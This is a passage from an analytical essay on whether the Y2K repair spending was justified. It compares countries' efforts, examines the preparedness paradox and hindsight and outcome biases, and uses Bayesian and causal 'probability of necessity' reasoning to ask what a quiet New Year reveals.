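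The same caution applies to the rest of the world as a whole. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reports that John Koskinen said on 1 January 2000 that the United States had spent 100 billion dollars and all other countries another 100 billion. According to the Senate committee, the United States had a quarter of the world's computers, so other countries spent about a third as much per computer. IDC's totals, which the committee also quotes, put the ratio at a little under half. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that other countries did less than the United States and still did a great deal.

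Russia is a better example for the sceptics. In a press report that the Co-Intelligence Institute republished, Robert Farish, an analyst in IDC's Moscow office, called it possibly the most "psychologically unprepared" country in the world. The Senate committee agrees that Russia spent less per head than the United States but doesn't say how much less.

The claim about South Korea looks weaker. Korea had a Y2K coordinator, who joined an international conference call on 4 January 2000 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, 2000). In a December 1999 poll by Ipsos (1999), 76 per cent of South Koreans with an opinion expected at least some economic damage, compared with 37 per cent of Americans. The poll doesn't show how much repair work Koreans did, but it makes it hard to believe that the country hadn't noticed the problem.

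The American groups also did more than the sceptics' summary suggests. A school that had not finished repairing its critical systems in September may have repaired most of them, and it had almost four months to finish the rest. The 1.5 million small firms that did nothing were about 6 or 7 per cent of the more than 23 million in the country, so most had taken some step.

Forty calls to a federal agency are also a poor measure of failures among small firms, because a shopkeeper whose accounts package prints the wrong year would normally ring the supplier. Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which cited surveys from before the date change in which more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches. The public had heard about almost none of them. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator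 Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people overseas had also kept quiet about their problems, out of embarrassment.

So there were more failures than anyone reported. Organisations might hide a billing error out of embarrassment, but people would have noticed a national blackout or thousands of businesses closing for a week. The sceptics are clearly right on the narrower point that the date fault caused no failures on that scale.

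### Why the late starters did so well

People who had worked on the repairs were also surprised. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K, told the press that the question was "plaguing all of us". They offered several explanations, but only after the event, so each needs some support of its own.

**Routine updates.** A firm that did nothing about Y2K could still receive repaired software, because a supplier's correction reaches every customer who installs the next version. Such protection from the work of others is a spillover. New hardware worked the same way, and Thomas says that many later PCs handled the date change correctly.

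Some fairly new PCs still failed. One version of the built-in start-up software from 1994–95 reset the clock to 1994, and other software could not override it, so the owner had to replace either the start-up software or the whole machine. An owner who did neither may have put up with the wrong date. The explanation is believable for small firms that ran packaged programs on ordinary PCs, but a count of how many of the 1.5 million had received such updates would make it much stronger.

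**Help from larger customers.** Motorola told reporters that its $225 million Y2K budget included helping its Asian suppliers find flaws. It also paid overtime for the support staff who kept paging and radio networks running in Italy over the New Year. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much multinational companies did for the countries they operated in.

Quiggin has two objections to the idea that unprepared countries benefited from other people's work. The first is that it contradicts the official story, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. The International Y2K Cooperation Center has a fair answer. Early starters had to test everything because they did not know which equipment was at risk. They found serious risks in only a small number of situations, and late starters could look up the results.

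He also asks why Australia didn't save its money and copy Italy, which is a harder question to answer. A medium-sized country could have spent less by letting the United States go first, although not every country could have waited, because there would then have been no results to learn from.

Late starters could use cheaper methods. By 1999 they could buy repair tools that had not existed in 1998, and many didn't need them. The Senate committee found that most repairs outside the United States were temporary "clock rollbacks", in which the operator sets the machine to an earlier year. If the operator chooses 1972, every date falls on the same day of the week as in 2000, and February has 29 days. This works for a controller that runs on its own, but it is useless for a bank that exchanges dated records with other banks.

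If this explanation is right, the late starters avoided harm because the required effort had become small, and we still can't tell how much harm there would have been without repairs. But the explanation can't account for the whole difference in spending. The Center's spending index for 50 countries adjusts each country's Y2K costs for its number of automated systems. The index runs from 318 dollars in Sweden to 2 dollars in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1. The largest reported fall in repair prices, from about 1.50 dollars a line to about 5 cents, is a ratio of 30 to 1. Even if Sweden had paid the highest price for everything and Bulgaria the lowest, Sweden would still have done about five times as much work per system.

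**Lower dependence on computers.** John Hamre, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world operated the way Americans did. The Center says that countries spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on information technology, but its own index doesn't support this. The index already adjusts for the number of systems, so every country would have had about the same figure if spending had been proportional to the number of systems.

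The Center might reply that a system matters more in Sweden than in Bulgaria because more depends on it. That may be true, but it is hard to check. The Senate committee acknowledged that little was known about how far other countries had automated their electricity and telephone networks.

Sceptics reject the explanation that countries with few repairs escaped serious failures because they depended less on computers. In eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, the columnist Larry Seltzer argues that if repairs had prevented serious failures, such failures should have appeared in poor countries that made none. Quiggin grants that very poor countries had few computers to fail, but calls the explanation absurd for a country like Italy. He adds that technically backward countries should have fared worst, because the danger supposedly lay in old mainframe programs. That would follow only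 if those countries had many such programs, but a country with few computers in 1975 would have little code left from that time. Lower dependence is a reasonable explanation for Bulgaria or Vietnam but a poor one for Italy.

Many organisations that were behind switched to manual operation for the New Year or kept extra staff on. When a temperature gauge failed at an aluminium plant in Venezuela, the operators carried on by hand. Bruce McConnell, the Center's director, expected more faults to appear now and then over the following weeks without combining into anything serious, according to International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K*.

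This explanation has the best support, and accepting it means largely accepting Quiggin's point. The President's Council wrote that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin replies that, in that case, most small firms had successfully followed a fix-on-failure policy. Koskinen, who had chaired the Council, came close to agreeing in a January 2000 interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* He thought a lot of people had made ad hoc repairs at the end and come through well, but said that organisations with millions of lines of code could never have done it that way.

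### When is it rational to wait?

Both men can be right, because the best policy depends on how much damage a failure would do. Fix on failure makes sense when the expected loss from waiting is smaller than the cost of acting in advance. The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, including the cost of the late repair.

Suppose a shop can pay a consultant 10,000 dollars to check its systems. Without the check, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 5,000 dollars. Its expected loss is 500 dollars, so the check costs 20 times as much as the expected loss. The shop should wait even if a failure is certain, because it would lose only 5,000 dollars.

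Suppose a bank can repair its software for 10 million dollars, and has a 90 per cent chance of losing 500 million if it does nothing. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 450 million dollars, or 45 times the cost of the repair. The repair is worth the money as long as the chance of failure is above 2 per cent, so the bank doesn't need to be confident that the danger is real.

These sums are for an organisation that fails alone. Many might fail in the same week, and repairs might drag on. Even if that quadrupled our shop's loss, its expected loss would rise only to 2,000 dollars, so it could still reasonably wait. A bank's failure would also hurt its customers and other banks, so a bank that counted only its own losses would do too little repair work.

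The shop that does nothing and the bank that repairs everything will both most likely get through the New Year without trouble. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the bank had wasted its 10 million dollars. The real organisations that did nothing were probably more like the shop, so their experience is a fair guide to how little other shops could safely have done, but a bad one for banks.

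### What the official reviews concluded

The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary. It relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, some of it supplied by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. This evidence had convinced the committee that the risks of inaction were too serious for a smaller effort. The committee was defending the decision based on what people knew at the time, so its conclusion could be correct even if the danger turned out to be small.

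It is a weaker defence of what people spent in late 1999. By then, the committee itself reports, testing had sharply reduced the expected failure rate for embedded chips. Quiggin argues that the evidence available early that year already justified a cheaper policy. Part of the disagreement is about how fast managers should have changed their minds.

The committee was hardly neutral, since it had spent almost two years urging people to act and devoted several pages of its report to its own contributions. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had a similar stake. McConnell said that hard work had "averted that crisis", and the Center complained about second-guessing by people who had not taken part. Yet one lesson in the Center's final report was close to Quiggin's view. The Center wrote that what mattered was whether critical services kept running, and it praised dealing with critical infrastructure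 first and leaving lesser problems for later.

Quiggin says that the Australian Senate took only five pages to conclude that 12 billion Australian dollars had been well spent. He complains that the government's Y2K Project Office, in its 17-page review, did not try to compare costs with benefits. He also suspects that the 12 billion figure is too high, because the federal government, which prepared more systematically than the rest of the country, budgeted only 544 million for its programme.

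There was little more analysis outside government. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) remarked on how little analysis anyone did after the date change. It attributed this to the popular view of Y2K as a non-event or a hoax, which left people with no reason to study it.

### All of the work, and the last part of it

In January 2000, IDC estimated that the United States had wasted up to 41 billion dollars on the Year 2000 problem, out of a total that ESJ's *After Midnight* (2000) gives as 122 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks the estimate down.

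| Overspending, in billions of dollars | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff at New Year | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Contingency planning | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| Repairs | 20–30 | 40–50 |
| Total | 31–41 | 66–76 |

Even by the higher American estimate of waste, about two-thirds of the money was usefully spent. More than 11 billion of the supposed waste went on contingency plans and standby staff, which are a form of insurance. Barton reports in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, compared such complaints to regretting a fire-insurance premium because the house didn't burn down. The comparison works for contingency plans, but less well for checking a microwave oven, where a moment's thought would have shown that there was no risk to insure against.

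Logan's stronger objection was to IDC's benchmark countries, such as Russia, which depended much less on technology than New Zealand did. IDC had statistics on the computerisation of 52 countries and could have adjusted for this difference. If it adjusted too little, the estimate of waste is too high.

*Execs back Y2K spending all the way* reports that Leon Kappelman, an American academic who specialised in Y2K, replied that about 25 per cent of all computing projects deliver nothing, so Y2K had wasted less than usual. His arithmetic doesn't support this, because he compared 41 billion dollars of American waste with a quarter of *worldwide* spending, about 71 billion. The 41 billion is a third of American spending. The worldwide waste of 66 to 76 billion is close to 25 per cent of worldwide spending, which would make Y2K about as wasteful as an ordinary computing project.

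These estimates, like most of the comparisons between countries, concern the last part of the spending. Comparing Italy with the United States can suggest that the second 97 dollars per telephone line bought very little, but it can't show what the first 97 bought, because both countries spent that much. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, calls the unaffected countries "clear evidence" that people had overstated the risks. For small firms, stand-alone equipment and the final round of checks, the evidence is about as clear as he says.

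To measure the value of all the repair work, we would need a large, heavily computerised organisation that had left its critical software alone. Koskinen said in his interview that the major banks around the world had worked on the problem together for several years, which rules out the most obvious candidates.

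## Why does successful prevention make a danger look small?

Successful prevention tends to make a danger look small because people never see the harm that was prevented. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and people who worked on the year 2000 repairs often explain the public's attitude this way. In American RadioWorks' *Why Look At Y2K?*, David Eddy, the Boston programmer said to have coined the term "Y2K", bets that most people would call the whole thing a hoax. He says nothing bad happened because so many people had worked so hard.

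### The term and its neighbours

The phrase is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it in 1949, at a congressional hearing about a toll crossing over San Francisco Bay. He meant that overspending on the armed forces could bankrupt the country, but the army needed enormous sums to be ready at all. As late as 2017, a consulting firm used the phrase to describe executives who felt well prepared for the changes they could least influence.

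The term's current meaning spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government that contained an outbreak early would see few deaths, and so have no clear evidence that it had needed to act. The idea was already familiar by then. During the H1N1 flu scare, Farhad Manjoo, a technology columnist, told WNYC Studios that if no epidemic came, people could say there had never been a problem, and that they remembered Y2K this way.

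Two older ideas are easy to confuse with the preparedness paradox. One is the *self-defeating prophecy*, a forecast that fails because people act on it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Umpleby describes how dire forecasts about Y2K might motivate people to fix their equipment, while official reassurance might make them complacent and so cause more disruption. Merton's idea concerns what happens, whereas the preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. A prophecy can therefore defeat itself without anyone underrating the danger, if everyone remembers why the forecast failed.

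The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a *prevention paradox*, in which a measure can greatly benefit a population but offer very little to each person in it. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disease, and another 1,000 people each have a 1 in 20 chance. The low-risk group will have about 100 cases and the high-risk group about 50. To prevent most of the cases, doctors must therefore treat a great many people, almost all of whom would have stayed well anyway. This is true even if everyone judges the danger correctly.

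### Why people might misjudge it

*Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes an experiment with students in Israel. The students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

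Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a further experiment he asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

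Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The successful one found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. In a newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 60.66 per cent in hindsight and 49.54 per cent in foresight, a gap very close to Fischhoff's. But participants who started with the hindsight instructions lowered their estimates by almost 10 points when the instructions changed to foresight, so they could largely set the outcome aside. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people showed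 the reverse of the usual effect when they rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable and inevitable after learning them, although they still misremembered their own expectations as closer to what had happened.

The bias is probably real, then, but a shift of about ten points is too small to turn belief in a serious threat into belief in a hoax. The bias is also an incomplete explanation, since people can think a quiet New Year was bound to happen *because* the programmers had done their work. To conclude that the danger was small, they must also overlook that work.

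The work was easy to overlook. A former IT director at a grocery chain told Uenuma that executives had not wanted to publicise their repairs because they feared headlines if the tills failed anyway. One programmer received lunch and a pen as a reward for a five-year project.

*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students judged the decision to be better when the patient lived than when he died, though the doctor knew the same things in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment using a preregistered plan in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the bias again.

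Taken alone, this bias should have favored the managers who ordered Y2K repairs and those who did nothing equally, because both got a good result. It works against the repairers only when an observer compares the two groups and sees no difference except the cost of the repairs.

In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined *near misses*, cases where only luck prevented a bad outcome. Participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by chance about as favourably as the manager of one that had simply succeeded. In another task, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risk with a simulated Mars rover than people who did not. These findings may help explain why the date faults of 1998 and 1999 alarmed so few people, since each one that ended well could be taken as evidence that such faults were harmless. They explain attitudes to the New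 Year itself less well, because defenders of the repairs attribute its good outcome to work rather than luck.

Inflated expectations made the remaining faults look even smaller. Two weeks into January, Bill Goodwin observed in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that a failure of American intelligence satellites would have been big news in any other week. The failure seemed trivial to people who had been waiting for an apocalypse.

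Voters may also discourage prevention. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election returns with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Slate calls Y2K a rare exception in a country that usually pays after the catastrophe, as it did after Hurricane Katrina.

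Anthony Finkelstein, a London computing professor who had warned against Y2K hysteria in the 1990s, thinks politicians had the opposite incentive in this case. In BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, he says that overreaction is less damaging for politicians than underreaction. Both accounts could be right. A politician can hope that the next flood will come after they have left office, but everyone knew when the year 2000 would arrive, and a minister who had ignored it would have been easy to blame.

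### How opinion changed

The mockery began on the first weekend of 2000, when some people were calling the bug a huge waste of money, according to Associated Press' *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite*. *When does the new millennium begin?* (Karl, 2000) quoted a Sydney Morning Herald writer who asked for a refund and a Cuban state newspaper that suspected a capitalist plot to sell computers. Websites that had urged people to stockpile food had their highest traffic yet, and Scientific American's *Y2What?* says much of it came from readers wondering how they had fallen for media hype.

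On 10 January Lee Benson, a columnist at the Deseret News, wrote that the 100 billion dollars America had spent was quite possibly "largely wasted". He had done nothing about his own computer, a 1993 model. When he switched it on, a fault made it give the date as "1-8-:0", but it otherwise worked normally.

By the middle of the month, Goodwin reported, American businesses were threatening to sue their suppliers. Critics were also repeating a claim that the Italian government had spent only 1.6 million pounds on the bug, but Gartner pointed out that this sum covered only the cost of running Italy's coordination office. By 25 January the joke had reached the British Parliament. Hansard (2000), the record of its debates, shows that Andrew Robathan, an MP, asked Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of Y2K, "what bug?" She answered that the Benefits Agency could not have gone on paying benefits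 without the repairs, and that the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Tesco had said their operations would have collapsed.

The wider public had not yet changed its view. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* covers a poll from four days before the date change, and CBS News' *Poll* covers one from the day after. In January 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K.

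| Poll | Favourable answer | Sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | Warnings were "necessary precautions": 59% | Warnings were "unnecessary overreactions": 38% |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | Few problems because of the time and effort spent fixing them: 63% | Problems not serious to begin with: 32% |
| YouGov, January 2024 | Serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | Exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

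In the first two days of 2000, the quiet New Year did not persuade most Americans that the danger had been small. Opinion appears to have reversed at some point in the next 24 years. Differences in wording may account for part of the change, because the three polls asked different things. YouGov's respondents had to choose between two answers that each combined more than one claim, and someone who thought the problem was real but overblown would probably have picked "exaggerated". When YouGov asked about concern alone, a smaller majority, 57 per cent, said people had worried too much. Even so, wording is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 63 to 14 per cent.

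Fear of the bug had faded well before 1 January 2000. In December 1998, 34 per cent of Americans expected major problems, according to Gallup (1999). A year later only 7 per cent did, though far more people had by then heard a great deal about the subject. The quiet outcome can't have caused that fall. People may not remember the decline clearly, since 72 per cent of YouGov's respondents remember most other people being concerned. Most people were concerned in December 1998, but by December 1999 only 29 per cent told Gallup they were.

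After the New Year there was little to correct the jokes. Umpleby had expected academic interest in Y2K to rise in January 2000, but he writes that the press and the public lost interest and organisations began to disband the teams that knew most about it.

The public did have good reason to trust some experts less. Much of the talk of disaster assumed that the repairs could not be finished in time. In a news story republished by the Cult Education Institute, Koskinen says that hype about the problem being unfixable misled more people than hype about its size. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes this belief to the way famous consultants work. Clients call them in only when a project is in serious trouble, so they come to believe that ordinary programmers can't cope. The quiet New Year proved those forecasters wrong about the repairs. People who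 remember only that experts predicted disaster, and that none came, will tend to think the experts were wrong about the fault too.

### The opposite error

A quiet outcome can also follow precautions that did nothing to bring it about. In mid-December 1999, 42 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they had stockpiled food and water or planned to. Shops stayed open and the water supply kept running, but nobody thinks this was because people had stockpiled.

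The mistake is harder to see when a precaution might have worked. CBS News also asked why there had been no terrorist attack over the New Year, and 59 per cent of respondents credited the government's precautions, while 32 per cent said the threats had not been serious. Respondents had split in nearly the same way on Y2K. The precautions against terrorism deserved some of the credit, since customs officers had arrested a man with explosives at the Canadian border in December. But few respondents can have known much about either programme, and the similar answers suggest that people tend to believe precautions work.

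Officials have an obvious reason to encourage this belief. In 2001 Beckett told Parliament, according to Hansard, that the government's preparations had been "an outstanding success" and that things "did not go right by accident". Britain was almost untouched, which is consistent with what she said, but it would have been just as untouched if the danger had been slight.

Koskinen has a different argument, which infers the harm the problem would have done from the effort that went into fixing it. He told Uenuma that companies don't spend 100 billion dollars on a problem they think is not serious, and that the people who knew most were spending the most. The spending is some evidence that companies thought the problem was serious, but not everyone who spent the money thought so. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who expected only small effects and kept this from his superiors,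 because he needed their commitment to get changes made.

"Nothing happened because we acted" fits any quiet outcome, so a defender of the repairs has to show a particular fault, the damage it would have done, and a repair that removed it. Bob Hammersley, a senior IT manager at Sainsbury's, came close when he told Goodwin that the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain would have "stopped dead". That claim is specific enough for an outsider to check against test records. But Hammersley was defending his own department's spending, and he did not say how long the tills would have been out of action.

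### What the label assumes

Calling something a preparedness paradox implies that people underrate a danger that was serious and that preparation reduced. With Y2K, people disagree about whether the danger was serious. A defender who answers a sceptic by saying "that's just the preparedness paradox" therefore assumes the conclusion and adds a theory about why the sceptic can't see it.

The psychological studies show that people in general are prone to certain errors. That is a reason to distrust a casual verdict on Y2K, but it doesn't show that the verdict is false. The studies also don't apply to everyone who holds it. Quiggin and Finkelstein both published the view in the 1990s that people were exaggerating the danger, so hindsight can't explain their opinion.

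On 12 January 2000 The Harvard Crimson published *Lauding the Y2K Hype*, an editorial accompanied by a dissent. The editorial board had heard of dialysis machines that would not run a necessary cleaning cycle, and treated such faults as small hints of what the repairs had prevented. The dissenter pointed out that Italy had spent far less and done fine. Both sides used the kind of evidence that can be examined directly, and neither could settle the matter by identifying a bias in the other.

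The word "paradox" fits some parts of Y2K better than others. It fits cases like the Rapier missile, where tests had shown that an important system would stop working, so anyone who now thinks there was nothing to fix is underrating a real danger. It doesn't fit the microwave ovens. We shouldn't apply it to the repair effort as a whole until someone has shown that the harm would have been large without the repairs.

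### Y2K as an argument against other warnings

According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite the quiet New Year as evidence that people shouldn't trust experts. It gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The American commentator Matt Walsh made the same kind of argument about the ozone hole and acid rain in 2022, when he suggested that they had never been worth worrying about because people no longer talked about them.

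Even if Y2K had been entirely overblown, that would be weak evidence against warnings about climate or vaccines, which come from different experts with different evidence. Medical researchers can measure the harm that occurs without a vaccine by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a trial. Climate scientists can measure warming while emissions continue, but nobody had an equivalent for Y2K.

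## How much does a good outcome reveal about difficulty?

Both sides of the argument over the year 2000 problem start from the same quiet New Year. John Koskinen took it as a sign that the repairs had succeeded, according to USINFO (2000), and sceptics took it as a sign that there had been little to repair. *Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an observation should change anyone's mind. It is a single multiplication:

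odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a quiet New Year was equally probable whether the danger was great or small, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

### The same outcome, with and without the work

In an invented example, a date fault is either "easy", meaning it would do slight harm if nothing were done about it, or "hard", meaning it would do serious harm. An observer thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

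If nobody repairs anything, a quiet outcome has a probability of 0.95 when the problem is easy and 0.05 when it is hard. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 in favour of "easy", so an observer who sees a quiet outcome lowers the probability they give to "hard" from 50 to 5 per cent.

Now suppose people make a great effort. The probability of a quiet outcome is 0.98 if the problem is easy and still 0.85 if it is hard, because the repairs will probably work. The ratio is only about 1.15, so the credence in "hard" falls to about 46 per cent. The table repeats both calculations for a sceptic and a believer.

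| Credence in "hard" beforehand | After a quiet outcome without effort | After a quiet outcome with great effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% | 89% |

If nobody made an effort to prevent the danger, a good outcome should lead even someone who was 90 per cent sure of it to think it probably wasn't there. After great effort, the same outcome should barely change the sceptic's view or the believer's. This resembles what happened after Y2K, when hardly anyone had changed their mind 25 years later, according to Quiggin's blog. If the quiet New Year had been their only evidence, neither side would have been stubborn for keeping its view.

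Serious trouble would have been much stronger evidence about difficulty than the quiet outcome was. After a great effort, its probability is 0.02 if the problem is easy and 0.15 if it is hard, so it would have raised a 50 per cent credence that the problem was hard to 88 per cent. The quiet outcome is weak evidence because it was likely whether the problem was easy or hard.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 0.85 chance that repairs would work on a hard problem. If that chance were only even, a quiet outcome would lower the credence in "hard" to 34 per cent. Many people who thought Y2K was dangerous also doubted that the repairs would be ready in time. A quiet New Year was surprising on their assumptions, so it should have lowered their confidence that the problem was hard more than it did for someone who had trusted the programmers.

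### Hard, and too hard for the effort

Those pessimists can reply that they were right about the danger and wrong about the repairs. To judge this reply, we need to distinguish two kinds of hard problem. A hard but fixable problem would cause serious harm if left alone, but the effort spent on it is enough to prevent that harm. Other hard problems need more effort than is spent on them.

If we give "easy", "hard but fixable" and "hard and not fixable by this effort" equal credence, and assume they would lead to a quiet outcome with probabilities 0.98, 0.85 and 0.05 respectively, we can find the credences after a quiet outcome by dividing each probability by their sum, 1.88. The new credences are about 52, 45 and 3 per cent. The quiet outcome nearly rules out a problem too hard for the effort, but it is only weak evidence about whether the problem was easy or was hard and people fixed it.

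This holds for a wide range of starting beliefs. Someone who was 80 per cent sure the repairs would fail, and split the rest equally between "easy" and "hard but fixable", would drop to 18 per cent after the good outcome. The ratio between "easy" and "hard but fixable" changes by the same factor of 1.15 whatever the starting beliefs. So the pessimists' reply is fair, because the New Year refuted forecasters who had called Y2K unfixable but did very little to refute those who had said only that it would be dangerous if left alone.

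A quiet outcome also puts an upper limit on how much work was needed. Unless luck was responsible, the work people did was enough, though far less might have been enough too.

### Effort goes where people expect danger

The arithmetic so far assumes that the amount of effort was unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. In practice people work harder where they expect danger, so the effort is itself evidence about difficulty. Suppose a hard problem attracts a great effort with probability 0.8 and an easy one with probability 0.4. An observer who starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that the problem is hard will raise that figure to 67 per cent on seeing a great effort, then lower it to 63 per cent after a quiet outcome, which is still higher than at the start.

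Koskinen's argument from the size of the spending has this form, and its strength depends on how much people would have spent on an easy problem. If auditors, lawyers and managers afraid of blame would have demanded nearly the same work anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and the spending is only weak evidence that the problem was hard. The argument also risks counting the same evidence twice if an observer's starting credence already reflects the engineers' warnings and firms spent the money because of those warnings.

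*Probabilities of causation*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, illustrates the distinction with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. Similarly, a bank's decision to spend millions on repairs is a clue to its risks. If a regulator had picked banks by lot and ordered them to spend the money, the spending would not indicate anything about their risks.

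Non-random effort also distorts comparisons between those who acted and those who didn't. Suppose 1,000 large firms repair their systems because they have the most to fear, while 1,000 small firms do nothing. The New Year passes without trouble at 970 of the large firms and 960 of the small ones. If only 400 of the large firms would have avoided trouble without repairs, the repairs protected at least 570, but comparing the two groups would suggest they helped only about 10.

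### The probability of necessity

Pearl calls this quantity the *probability of necessity*. For a preventive action, it is the chance that the harm would have occurred without the action, given that people acted and the harm did not occur. Epidemiologists and courts ask the same kind of question about harmful exposures, such as whether a patient would have stayed well "but for" a chemical. Among the large firms, the probability of necessity is 570 out of 970, or 59 per cent. The naive comparison with the small firms gives 1 per cent.

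A later paper with the same main title, by Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, sets out when anyone can calculate this from observed rates. In the simplest case,

probability of necessity = 1 − (quiet rate without the action / quiet rate with it)

The formula depends on two assumptions. *Exogeneity* means those who acted and those who didn't would have fared alike under the same treatment, as if someone had assigned the action at random. *Monotonicity* means the action never causes the harm it is supposed to prevent.

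When exogeneity fails, Tian and Pearl add a correction. They take the quiet rate among firms that did nothing, subtract what the quiet rate would have been if no firm had acted, and divide the result by the share of all firms that acted and stayed quiet. If no firm had repaired anything, 400 large firms and 960 small ones would have stayed quiet, which is 68 per cent of the 2,000. The correction is therefore (0.96 − 0.68) / 0.485, or about 0.58. Adding it to the naive 0.01 gives the right answer, 0.59. But the calculation needs the figure of 400, which nobody could have observed because all the large firms acted.

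Monotonicity matters because, without it, even a perfectly random trial can leave the probability of necessity unknown. Suppose such a trial finds that half of the repaired systems fail, and so do half of the unrepaired ones. The repair may do nothing, or it may rescue every system that would have failed and break every system that would have worked. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the probability of necessity is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the repair works, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range of possible values.

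Y2K repairs did break some systems, so monotonicity is strictly false there, but this probably matters little. Even if repairs caused the trouble at all 30 of the large firms that had it in the invented example, the probability of necessity would be 62 per cent instead of 59. Ignoring the fact that effort was not random had a much larger effect, changing the figure from 59 per cent to 1 per cent.

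The probability of necessity can also be calculated for the observer who started with even odds. Averaged over "easy" and "hard", a quiet outcome had a probability of 0.915 with the effort and 0.50 without it. After a quiet New Year, this observer should therefore put the probability that the work prevented serious harm at 1 − 0.50 / 0.915, or about 45 per cent, and think it slightly more likely that the work made no difference.

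### What can separate easy from fixed

An observation helps to separate an easy problem from a hard one that people fixed only if the two would make it differently probable. Six kinds of evidence can do this:

- **Trials without the protection.** Engineers leave a system unprotected somewhere that a failure will do little damage. Setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system was a trial of this kind, though it covered one system at a time.
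- **Comparison groups.** People who took no action show what inaction leads to, provided they faced the same danger and nobody else's work protected them.
- **Harm by level of effort.** Among groups equally exposed to a serious danger, those that did less should suffer more. If they don't, either the danger was small or even the least active group had done enough.
- **Logs of faults found.** A useful log records what each fault would have done and how long the recovery would have taken, as well as the number of faults.
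- **Modelled counterfactuals.** Scientists who understand the mechanism well enough can calculate what would have happened without the action.
- **Forecasts recorded beforehand.** These count when the two sides predicted different things and committed themselves before the result.

Two of Thomas's stories show how a log can be incomplete. When engineers set the clocks at London's Millennium Dome to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, so many errors followed that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. This shows that there were many faults, but not whether any would have disrupted the party. Heathrow Airport told him it would have to close if its lifts failed, but he doesn't say that anyone found a date fault in them.

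A forecast can come true without showing which explanation for it is right. According to E-Commerce Times, the International Y2K Cooperation Center based its forecast of moderate trouble on dedicated effort, society's general resilience and the limited use of digital controls. Defenders of the repairs can cite the first reason and sceptics the other two, so the quiet New Year could not be evidence for one side over the other. The sceptics' prediction that even unprepared countries would be fine was a much better test, because officials had predicted the opposite.

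### How spillovers spoil a comparison

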